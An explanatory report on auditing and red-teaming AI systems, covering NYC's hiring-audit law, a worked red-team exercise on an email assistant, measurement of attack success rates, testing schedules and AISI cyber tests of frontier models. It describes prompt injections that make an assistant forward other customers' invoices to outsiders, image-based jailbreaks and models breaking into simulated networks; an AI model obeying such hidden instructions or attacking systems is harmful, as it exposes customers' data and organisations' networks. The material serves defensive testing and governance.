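Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the right agency.

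The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and its reviews of audits, but declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to look for violations proactively. Because most test complaints were misdirected, the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

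The law has made public some impact ratios that would otherwise have stayed private. None of these studies shows that the law made hiring fairer. Auditing employers one at a time would also miss a harm that arises when many of them use similar models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) estimated that shared biases could shut out between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants across employers, depending on demographic group.

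An annual audit can also become outdated before it expires. An employer might pass an audit in January, switch to a new model in March and add a description of its culture to the prompt in May. The audit would remain valid until the following January, even though Karvonen and Marks found that the last change alone could create a large gap. A new procedure can also change who advances, even with the same model. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared a single model call with a discussion between two agents on 191 borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, the two methods had similar overall pass rates. The single call consistently advanced 43 applications and the discussion 36, but only 24 consistently advanced under both. The study didn't examine demographic groups, so the effect on fairness is unknown, but an audit of the single call would be little help in predicting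 who advances after a discussion.

The city limits the age of the audit but not the age of the hiring records it uses. Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. They could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a successor in 2024. Without version numbers, they also couldn't tell whether a changed ratio reflected a different tool or different applicants. An employer can avoid this problem by recording the model, prompt and selection threshold with every result, and repeating the paired test whenever one of them changes.

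## How a red-team exercise is run and what becomes of its findings

The email assistant could pass its regression suite, treat customers with different names alike, and still forward private emails when a stranger hides an instruction in a complaint. Someone has to look for such attacks, and how much the company gains from the search depends on what it decides beforehand and what it does with the findings.

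### An exercise on the email assistant

Before the company lets the assistant send replies on its own, the testers should start by listing the harms that matter most. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team and advise starting from possible consequences, then working backwards to the ways someone could cause them. For this assistant, the worst harms are probably leaking a customer's data, promising refunds the company doesn't owe, sending malicious links under the company's name, and mishandling a customer in distress. A tasteless joke would be embarrassing, but testers should spend much less time on it.

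Next, the testers decide whom to imitate. They might play a scammer who wants customer data, a dishonest customer who wants a larger refund, or an honest customer who causes harm by accident, for example by forwarding a long thread that contains somebody else's instructions. Microsoft's testers play both attackers and ordinary users, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it unintentionally. For each attack, Microsoft's testers record the system, the person they imitated, the techniques, the weakness and the consequence.

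The company then sets the scope. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, including which version is under test, what protections it already has and how much risk is acceptable. The company should also write down which result would stop the release. One clear rule is to stop it if any customer's data reaches an outside address. People will agree on this rule more easily before anyone has found a leak.

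It seems sensible to let the testers read the assistant's prompt and logs, even though an outside attacker can't, because an attacker may have months and the testers perhaps two weeks. Their report should identify any finding that depended on this extra access.

The testers also need a copy of the system that can't hurt anyone, with invented customers, a mail server that captures outgoing messages instead of delivering them, and a refund system that moves no real money. The copy's permissions should match those in production, because a copy with fewer permissions could hide the leaks the testers are looking for. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) similarly tested agents on imitations of 24 workplace services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. The attacker could change only text that an outsider could plausibly write, such as an incoming email.

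Dingeto and Leeney's classes of attack are a reasonable starting list for an agent that writes to people. An attacker can use an injection to try to change a message's recipient or content, or to add their own link to the agent's reply. Two further classes, attempts to extend how the agent used its tools, worked at most 2% of the time because the user's request set an explicit limit, such as updating only one field. When an assistant answers customers unsupervised, no employee sets such limits in each request, so the company has to build them into the software.

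People and software are good at different parts of the search for weaknesses. A person can notice that the assistant becomes too generous when a customer mentions a bereavement, and software can then try that idea in hundreds of wordings. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates variations of an attack, sends them to the system and scores the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models could adequately judge simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but that specialists were needed to assess answers about medicine or cybersecurity. For the email assistant, useful testers would include someone who has handled refund complaints and someone who writes Portuguese.

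Suppose the testers find that hidden text in a complaint gets the assistant to send another customer's invoice to an outside address. They have to rate the finding's severity. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data without any user action, and "Important" if a user has to click something. On this scale, the fault would be Important if an employee has to send each draft, and Critical if the assistant sends them on its own.

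Microsoft (2023) added these AI categories to its ordinary security ratings, and has added others since. An injection that only changes the content of an output counts as a content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately. The scale is therefore little help in rating a reply that promises the wrong refund, and a company using it needs its own levels for such harms.

The report should give an engineer enough detail to reproduce each finding: the version, the class of attack, the starting state of the mailbox, the number of attempts and successes, and what the assistant did. It should also name the person responsible for the repair and give a deadline.

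The weakest repair is a new line in the prompt telling the assistant to ignore hidden instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information it has received. On that assumption, it is better to limit the assistant to the records of the customer who wrote in, as recommended earlier.

Then the testers try again. They should vary the original email's wording, the language, the place where the instruction appears and what it asks for, because a filter might block only the exact wording used before. The engineer who wrote the repair shouldn't choose the variants. The retest also needs ordinary complaints, since an assistant that refused to read attachments would resist many attacks but couldn't help a customer who sent a photo of a torn jacket. Dingeto and Leeney's combined score for security and usefulness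 gives credit only if the attack fails and the agent still completes the legitimate task.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, and Microsoft reports more than 100 in 2025. One operation can cover several products, but the company reviews thousands of releases a year, so most releases can't have had their own operation. The team concentrates on new technologies and high-impact risks. It only looks for faults, and the product teams fix them. This keeps the testers from judging their own fixes, but the product teams have launch deadlines to meet.

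The January 2025 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues draws on more than 80 operations since 2021. Many of the successful attacks were simple. One model usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when the request was in an image. In another operation, the testers found that a video application relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Testers who examined only the model would have missed this ordinary software fault. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

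The paper also reports that larger versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 followed users' instructions more closely, which may make them more susceptible to jailbreaks. A company that upgrades its assistant to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the new version will resist attacks as well as the old one did.

The team also looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet. For example, it connected a language model to speech software to see whether the model could carry out a scam in conversation. A standard set of harmful prompts would not have tested this combination.

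By 2026 the team had shifted to studying attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory and ways to detect hidden backdoors in models with public weights. Microsoft has also spread some of the work beyond the red team. More than 3,000 of its engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for agents, a practice in which teams try to identify possible attacks while still designing a system.

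Over the past year the company also worked with ten outside firms that have general red-teaming expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute allow government evaluators to test its systems.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, states that many of the most dangerous failures require expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no internal team fully has. It announces unconditional gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The lack of conditions protects the labs' independence, but it also means that they needn't test any Microsoft product. The gifts are therefore more useful for supporting research than for producing evidence for a particular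 release gate.

### Turning a finding into a repeated test

A repaired fault can return when somebody changes the prompt, the model or a tool. Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 partly to catch such returns. Engineers use it to write a red-team finding as an automated test in the same format as their other software tests. For the leaked invoice, the test could work like this:

1. A short piece of code connects RAMPART to a test copy of the assistant.
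2. The test places a complaint with a hidden instruction in the mailbox and asks the assistant to handle it.
3. An evaluator checks which tools the assistant used and what changed. The run fails if the assistant opened another customer's record or wrote to an outside address, even if its reply to the customer was perfect.
4. RAMPART repeats the run and compares the share of safe runs with the required share.
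5. The test runs again whenever an engineer changes the assistant, and a failure blocks the change.

For this finding, the company should require every run to be safe, because an assistant that leaked an invoice in one run out of five would pass under the 80% rule discussed earlier.

RAMPART also moves testing to the engineers who build the agent. They write and run the tests, and treat a failure like any other bug. If they give the agent access to a calendar, they can add a test for malicious calendar invitations in the same code change. This is probably RAMPART's main advantage over a written report, which engineers may not open again after the exercise.

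But a test like this can't discover an attack that nobody has thought of. RAMPART can generate variations, and its coverage is most mature for injections in documents, emails and similar material. Microsoft leaves the search for new kinds of attack to PyRIT and dedicated red teams. If the assistant passes 300 such tests, the company has good evidence that 300 old faults haven't returned, but much less evidence about an attack that combines two tools in a way no tester has tried.

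Fixed tests can also understate the danger from a known class of attack. Dingeto and Leeney compared a single attempt with repeated attempts, and then with an attacker model that adapted after each failure. Repetition raised the attack success rate by 13.6 percentage points, and adaptation added another 8.3. The second gain is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +21 points.

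### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Suppose one outside firm reports a 10% attack success rate against the assistant, and another reports 30% six months later. The assistant may have become less safe, or the second firm may have tried harder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons don't show which explanation is right.

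Two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. The same is true in medical trials. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that does not show that the new treatment is better.

Comparisons often fail the first condition because the methods get different numbers of attempts. In one study, a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. But the new method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the established method was judged on a single response. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

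Chouldechova and colleagues also repeatedly sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2 7B, using a setting that makes its responses more varied. After 50 attempts at each request, they had succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study, which used a somewhat different judge, had scored 88% on the same model. Most of the sophisticated methods' apparent advantage over a single plain request could therefore come from having more attempts.

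The choice of goals also matters. The earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered that only one of its ten requests about political activity clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering the harmless ones would make a model look less safe than it is.

Even with the same goals and number of attempts, a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In the paper's example, attacks really succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The error rates below follow from the example's other figures:

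| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **True attack success rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **Successful attacks that the judge recognises** | 76% | 90% |
| **Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes** | 16% | 30% |
| **Judge's overall accuracy** | 80% | 80% |
| **Measured attack success rate** | 46% | 60% |

The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so the company has to measure both kinds of error separately for each system. It can then apply the correction for judge errors described earlier.

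Results also vary with the attacker. Dingeto and Leeney used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write attacks on eight models and found success rates from 32% to 81%. Because they had also used Haiku to filter the scenarios, they treat the absolute rates as upper bounds and give more weight to the models' ranking. The rates include partly successful attacks.

The paper is inconsistent about scenarios in which the attacker fails to produce a valid attack. It describes them both as excluded from the calculation and as counted as failed attacks. This affected up to 14 of the 215 scenarios for a given model, enough to change an 80% attack success rate by about five points.

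The company can still compare its own assistant before and after a repair. It should keep the goals, attacker, number of attempts and judge the same, and have people check the judge's verdicts on both versions. It shouldn't rank two vendors' products by success rates from exercises that differed on these points.

Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt exercises that only aim to show that a failure is possible. If a tester gets the assistant to send a real customer's invoice to a stranger, the company has a serious fault however many attempts the attack took. The number of attempts still helps the company decide how urgently to fix it.

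### The charge of "security theatre"

Some critics doubt that red-teaming makes systems much safer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that red-teaming also reassures the public, governments and investors. A company can therefore benefit from announcing an exercise whatever the testers find.

Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from the early years of AI chatbots, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Testers found problems in all six, but no exercise led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half included published examples of the harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". *Security practices in AI development* (2025) also criticizes the lack of standards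 for reports and for judging repairs.

The lack of blocked releases is weaker evidence against red-teaming than it first appears. Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports, and a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report about it. An exercise can also improve a product without stopping its release. In two of the cases, testing continued for six to seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues note that red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It is harder to establish what the companies did about the faults they found.

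Practitioners accept part of the criticism. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track the findings, fix the most serious ones and check that the fixes don't cause new problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues reply that no amount of testing can guarantee security. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

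Making attacks harder is a realistic aim, but it gives the company an easy excuse for failure. If testers break the system again after the repairs, the company can say that attacks now take more effort. It should therefore measure that effort, for example by recording, before and after each round, how many hours a skilled tester needs to cause a leak.

Interviews with testers suggest that managers sometimes don't want serious findings. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Testing often started only after engineers had built the software, when a fundamental flaw was expensive to fix. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later.

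Another tester's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors connected to it. Furious managers ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it was part of the system's architecture. The exercise found the flaw, but it came too late and the testers had too little authority.

Other exercises were too narrow to find much. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat those terms. A chatbot could pass this test and still give dangerous advice that used none of the listed terms. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, since regulators would pursue the worst offender.

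Testers also tended to have little standing. One project had six junior red-teamers and seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team was four part-time interns. This falls well short of the "effective challenge" that banking regulators expect from reviewers. Eleven testers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, so automation hadn't made up for the shortage of people.

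The study shows how a company can hold an exercise, find a critical flaw and still leave it in place. It can't show what share of findings organisations fix or how common these problems are. Ren and colleagues found some participants through earlier ones, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and several were university researchers.

Testers' materials can also be a weakness. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse sets of hostile prompts. They found that these practitioners' ideas of risk often left out the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. Some harms appear only over several messages, or in another language or culture. A borrowed list of single prompts probably won't test how a system responds to a customer writing for the fifth time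 about the same missing refund.

The company with the email assistant can avoid some of these problems by holding a first exercise while it can still change the design, and by having the testers report to the executive who approves the release. The product team should not be able to close a serious finding by itself. At the gate, the executive should see a record such as "14 findings: 11 repaired and retested, 2 accepted until 1 March, 1 open", with a full description of the open finding.

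## How often to red-team

An executive who reads that engineers have repaired 11 of 14 findings knows how safe the email assistant was when the testers finished. The assistant and its attackers will both change, so the company has to decide when to test again. It can schedule exercises by calendar, hold one after each trigger (an event, such as a new tool or model version, that requires a new review or exercise), or run automated attacks continuously.

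### What each kind of schedule catches

Red-teaming on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a test is needed. A quarterly exercise can catch faults from a dozen small prompt edits that each seemed too minor to report, and testers can use what attackers have learned since the last one. The company also knows the cost in advance and can book good testers early. The main disadvantage is the delay in finding faults. If faults appear at random times and each exercise finds them all, a fault goes undetected for an average of six and a half weeks under a quarterly schedule and six months under an annual one. The company also pays for some exercises when little has changed.

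Triggered exercises remove most of that wait when a fault comes from a known change. If the company gives the assistant access to customers' calendars, testers can attack the new feature before any customer uses it. But somebody has to recognise the trigger, and the people best placed to do so usually have a launch date to meet, which gives them a reason to overlook it. The cost is also hard to predict, and good testers may be busy in the week the company needs them. If only internal changes count as triggers, a system that nobody changes will never trigger an exercise, even if attackers improve.

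Automated tools can attack a test copy of the assistant every night, which catches the return of an old fault within a day. They can also find new variations of known attacks. OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and then improved its safeguards against them. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used new training techniques, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from red-teaming.

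Like RAMPART's tests, continuous testing is poor at finding new kinds of attack, and staff still have to read the results. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 unsuccessful attempts a night and its model judge wrongly counts 1% of them as successes. An employee then has ten false alarms to check every morning, and will probably check them less carefully after a month.

### What published standards require

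AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires certified providers to have expert third parties test their agents at least every three months. The tests cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended scope, hallucinations, unauthorised tool use and other high risks the provider has identified. The requirement on prompt injection and similar attacks gives no interval, but the controls listed under it include comprehensive testing at least quarterly. These July 2026 requirements appear in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that wrote the standard.

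The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that contributes to the standard, describes certification as quarterly red-teaming plus an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. It estimates that certification takes most organisations about four to eight weeks. The process includes fixing gaps before the tests begin, so it costs much more than the testers' fee.

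A deployer that buys a certified agent shouldn't rely on the certificate alone. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the deployer should ask for the latest quarterly retest. It should also check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, because the provider chooses what to certify.

Zeltser also describes a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by insuring an unsafe agent. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated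 false confidence". Four tests a year by the same team with the same methods may therefore all miss the same fault.

Other standards set longer intervals but combine them with triggers. HITRUST, a security certification body, calls for AI red-teaming, penetration testing or a similar assessment before a new model goes into use, before major infrastructure changes, and at least annually after that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* call for independent audits at least every 12 months, and after significant changes or when new risks emerge. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* set the same annual minimum for organisations that use other firms' AI. These audits aren't red-team exercises, but auditors should look for records of red-team exercises by independent specialists.

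Security rules for conventional systems are similar. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires a penetration test (a simulated attack on a company's systems) at least every 12 months and after significant changes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected financial firms to run a threat-led test, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems, at least every three years. These tests cost more and are riskier than ordinary penetration tests.

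| | Longest interval | Trigger or adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| **AIUC-1** | Three months for outside tests; a year for the audit | Internal tests before changes that need formal approval |
| **HITRUST** | A year | New models; new or significantly modified infrastructure |
| **Cloud Security Alliance** | A year for independent audits | Significant changes; emerging risks |
| **PCI DSS** | A year for penetration tests | Significant changes |
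| **Digital Operational Resilience Act** | Three years for threat-led tests | Supervisors can shorten or lengthen the interval |

Quarterly and annual red-teaming schedules probably come from accounting and auditing conventions rather than estimates of how quickly AI systems develop faults. A company can make its own rough estimate.

### A simple model of the best interval

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. New faults appear in the email assistant at a rate of λ per week, and each costs h dollars per week until somebody finds it. The company holds an exercise every T weeks. Each exercise costs c dollars and finds every fault, and engineers repair them immediately.

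During one interval, λT faults appear. Each lasts T/2 weeks on average, because some appear just after an exercise and others just before the next. They therefore cost λT × hT/2 per interval, or λhT/2 per week. Adding the cost of the exercises gives:

cost per week = c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + λh/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/λh)

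Suppose an exercise costs $40,000, a new fault appears every two weeks (λ = 0.5), and each fault costs $5,000 a week. The best interval is √(80,000/2,500), or about 5.7 weeks.

| Interval | Exercises, per week | Unfound faults, per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 week** | $40,000 | $1,250 | $41,250 |
| **5.7 weeks** | $7,071 | $7,071 | $14,142 |
| **13 weeks** | $3,077 | $16,250 | $19,327 |
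| **52 weeks** | $769 | $65,000 | $65,769 |

The company can benefit from this calculation even with rough estimates. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, and because of the square root, the company would have to misjudge h by a factor of four to make an error that large. In this example, however, an annual schedule costs more than four times as much as the best one.

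The same formula shows why automated testing can run so often. If a run costs $200, the best interval is 0.4 weeks, or about three days. But this assumes the run finds every fault, which is the least realistic part of the model.

Suppose instead that each exercise has a chance p of finding any given fault. A fault lasts half an interval until the first exercise, and then survives 1/p − 1 further intervals on average. The total wait is T(1/p − 1/2), so:

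T = √(c / (λh(1/p − 1/2)))

If p is 0.5, the average wait rises from half an interval to one and a half intervals, and the best interval falls to about 3.3 weeks. On a quarterly schedule, a fault would last almost 20 weeks on average.

This version assumes that a fault missed in March has another 50% chance of being found in June, which is doubtful if the same people return with the same tools. Suppose the testers always find half of the faults and never find the other half. The overall rate is still 50%, but the best interval is 8 weeks instead of 3.3, because repeating the exercise doesn't reveal the other half. Running fewer exercises saves money, which the company should spend on different testers. To check for this problem, it can have a new team attack a version that the usual team has just finished testing.

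Repairs also take time. If each takes four weeks, the delay costs 0.5 × $5,000 × 4 = $10,000 a week, no matter how often the company runs exercises. That is more than undiscovered faults cost on the best schedule, so this company should probably hire another engineer before it pays for more exercises.

Faults don't appear at a steady rate either. A model upgrade may introduce six in one afternoon, and then none may appear for two months. A triggered exercise before the upgrade is better than one at the average interval. Scheduled exercises are then needed only to catch faults that come from unreported changes and from attackers' progress.

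The model is least useful for rare catastrophic harm. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of causing a $50 million loss. Its expected cost is $5,000 a week, so the formula again gives 5.7 weeks. But the company could absorb a steady loss of $5,000 a week, while a single loss of $50 million might bankrupt it. The probability is also little better than a guess, and the best interval varies widely with it, from under two weeks at 1 in 1,000 to about 18 weeks at 1 in 100,000. For harms this severe, the company should limit what the assistant can do and test it before release, rather than accept six weeks of exposure because the average cost looks reasonable. It also has to include customers' losses in h, or it will test too rarely to protect them.

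### Why results expire when the system stays the same

The model also assumes that attackers never improve. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how quickly a good result can become outdated. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the network took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

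GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the unfinished twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Constantin reports that the median time and cost fell from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

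The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Twelve successes against one network are also weak evidence about other networks.

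The comparison between models is still informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off. A company that tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol could have reported no problems and changed nothing, and its report would have been badly misleading once GPT-6 Astra existed. Even the institute had expected the network to hold for "a lot longer", according to its chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

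Other tests found a smaller but still large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older, less well-defended AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

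The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured in the time human experts would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months. At the faster rate, the length grows about 1.6-fold between quarterly exercises and nearly sixfold between annual ones. That makes a year-old result hard to trust, although attacks on a particular company don't necessarily become six times as likely to succeed.

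Developers' safeguards delay attackers' access to these abilities, but perhaps not for long. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the leading ones in AISI's internal cyber evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

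Attackers already use these tools. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers often combine cheap open models with software originally designed for red-teaming. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. So the immediate danger for most companies is that attackers will find ordinary faults sooner, which raises h in the model. If h doubles, the best interval falls from 5.7 weeks to 4. After the December results, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in leading models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

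Zero Energy tested attacks on a network, not hidden instructions in customer emails, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection. A better model may well write better injections too, and the company can check by rerunning its old attacks and then giving a stronger model the same goals and number of attempts. If the old attacks now work, something in the assistant has changed. If only the stronger attacker succeeds, the assistant may be the same as before but is no longer safe enough.

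The record of a clean result should therefore include the attacker and an expiry date, for example: "GPT-5.6 Sol made 300 attempts with full access to the prompt and caused no leaks. This result is valid until 1 March, or until a clearly stronger attacking model is available."

### Schedules for a small deployer and a large developer

The company with the email assistant can't afford the schedule in the first example, which would cost about $370,000 a year. It could reduce the harm from each fault instead. If stricter limits on refunds and customer records cut h from $5,000 a week to $1,000, the best interval rises to about 13 weeks, and quarterly testing becomes reasonable. Most of the quarterly exercises can also be much smaller than the $40,000 one. A workable schedule would be:

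- **At every change:** run the automated tests based on past findings, and block the change if one fails.
- **Every week:** run an automated attack tool against a test copy, even if nobody has changed the assistant.
- **Every three months:** have two employees spend two days on attacks that the tool doesn't cover, and repeat the automated attacks with the strongest model the company can use for this purpose.
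- **Every year, and before the assistant gets a new model or new powers:** hold a full exercise with outside testers, and change the firm from time to time.

The weekly runs are cheap and catch known problems. The two-day exercises let people who understand refund complaints try ideas that no tool contains, and they limit how far the company falls behind attackers. If money is short, the company should postpone the annual exercise and keep the one it runs before granting new powers, because a new power can suddenly increase the possible harm.

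Suppose instead that a large developer's products gain two new faults each week, each fault costs $500,000 a week across millions of users, and an exercise costs $200,000. The formula gives an interval of four to five days, which is too short to plan, run and report on an exercise. The developer therefore needs a permanent red team and continuous automated attacks. It should also bring in outside specialists at least every quarter, varying the firms and languages, because its own team will tend to miss the same things repeatedly.

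The developer also needs triggers for red-teaming based on what its models can do. When early tests of Astra couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber risk, the highest level OpenAI defines, the company scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. This seems better than waiting for a scheduled exercise, because a model's abilities can jump between exercises.

A developer has its new model before attackers do. Before release, it should use that model to attack its own products, in a secure environment and with the model's safeguards off. If the new model defeats protections that held against the old one, the developer can fix them and warn business customers whose own tests relied on the older, weaker model.

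## Which changes require a new review

A new model version is an obvious trigger for a review, but the email assistant's behaviour depends on much more than its model. An employee can change that behaviour by rewriting a paragraph of the prompt or adding a document to a shared folder, and may not think of either as a release. The company therefore needs a list of the parts that affect the assistant's behaviour and a way to detect changes to them.

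### The parts that can change behaviour

| Part | What to record | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The provider's exact version name | A new version obeys hidden instructions more readily |
| **System prompt** (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model) | The full text | Somebody shortens the paragraph on refunds |
| **Default settings** | Reasoning effort, length limits, number of retries | The assistant thinks for less time about difficult complaints |
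| **Tools and permissions** | Each tool's version and description, and the account's access rights | A tracking tool starts to return notes that strangers can write |
| **Memory** | What the assistant may store, for whom and for how long | A false claim in one email affects a later reply |
| **Retrieved data** | The version of each policy document, and who may add one | Last year's refund policy reappears in the folder |
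| **Safety filters** | Their versions and thresholds | A looser filter lets a malicious link through |
| **Users and purpose** | Who writes in, and what the assistant is for | Customers start to use it to report injuries |

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's paper on EU law, also counts changes in human oversight as a reason for a new review. If the employee who reads the assistant's alerts leaves and nobody takes over, the risk rises even though the software hasn't changed.

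A system's purpose can also change without anyone modifying the system. In one of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose chatbot. Some HR employees use it to summarise CVs, and then to compare candidates. The chatbot is now influencing who gets a job, and no software test would reveal this. The company could find out by reading a sample of conversations every few months and checking them against the purpose recorded in its inventory.

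A release record identifies one exact combination of these parts and lists its test results, its open findings and the approver's name. For example, release 42 of the assistant might consist of a particular model version, prompt 17, medium reasoning effort, three tools and a refund cap of $200.

People forget to update records, so software should detect most changes. It can calculate a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the assistant starts, the harness compares the hashes of the prompt, settings and tool descriptions with those in the approved record. If one doesn't match, the harness should load the last approved release and alert somebody.

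Some parts can't be frozen this way, because new customer emails arrive all day and the assistant's memory changes as it works. For these, the company can record the rules, such as "the assistant may remember a customer's order number for 30 days", and start each test from a saved copy of the data. The record is also limited to what the company can see. It can compare prompt 17 with prompt 18, but it can't inspect a rented model, so it can record only the name the provider gives it.

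### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, but not the API, through which other firms' software calls the models directly.

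| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower default reasoning effort** | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| **Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning** | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| **Limits on the length of replies** | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

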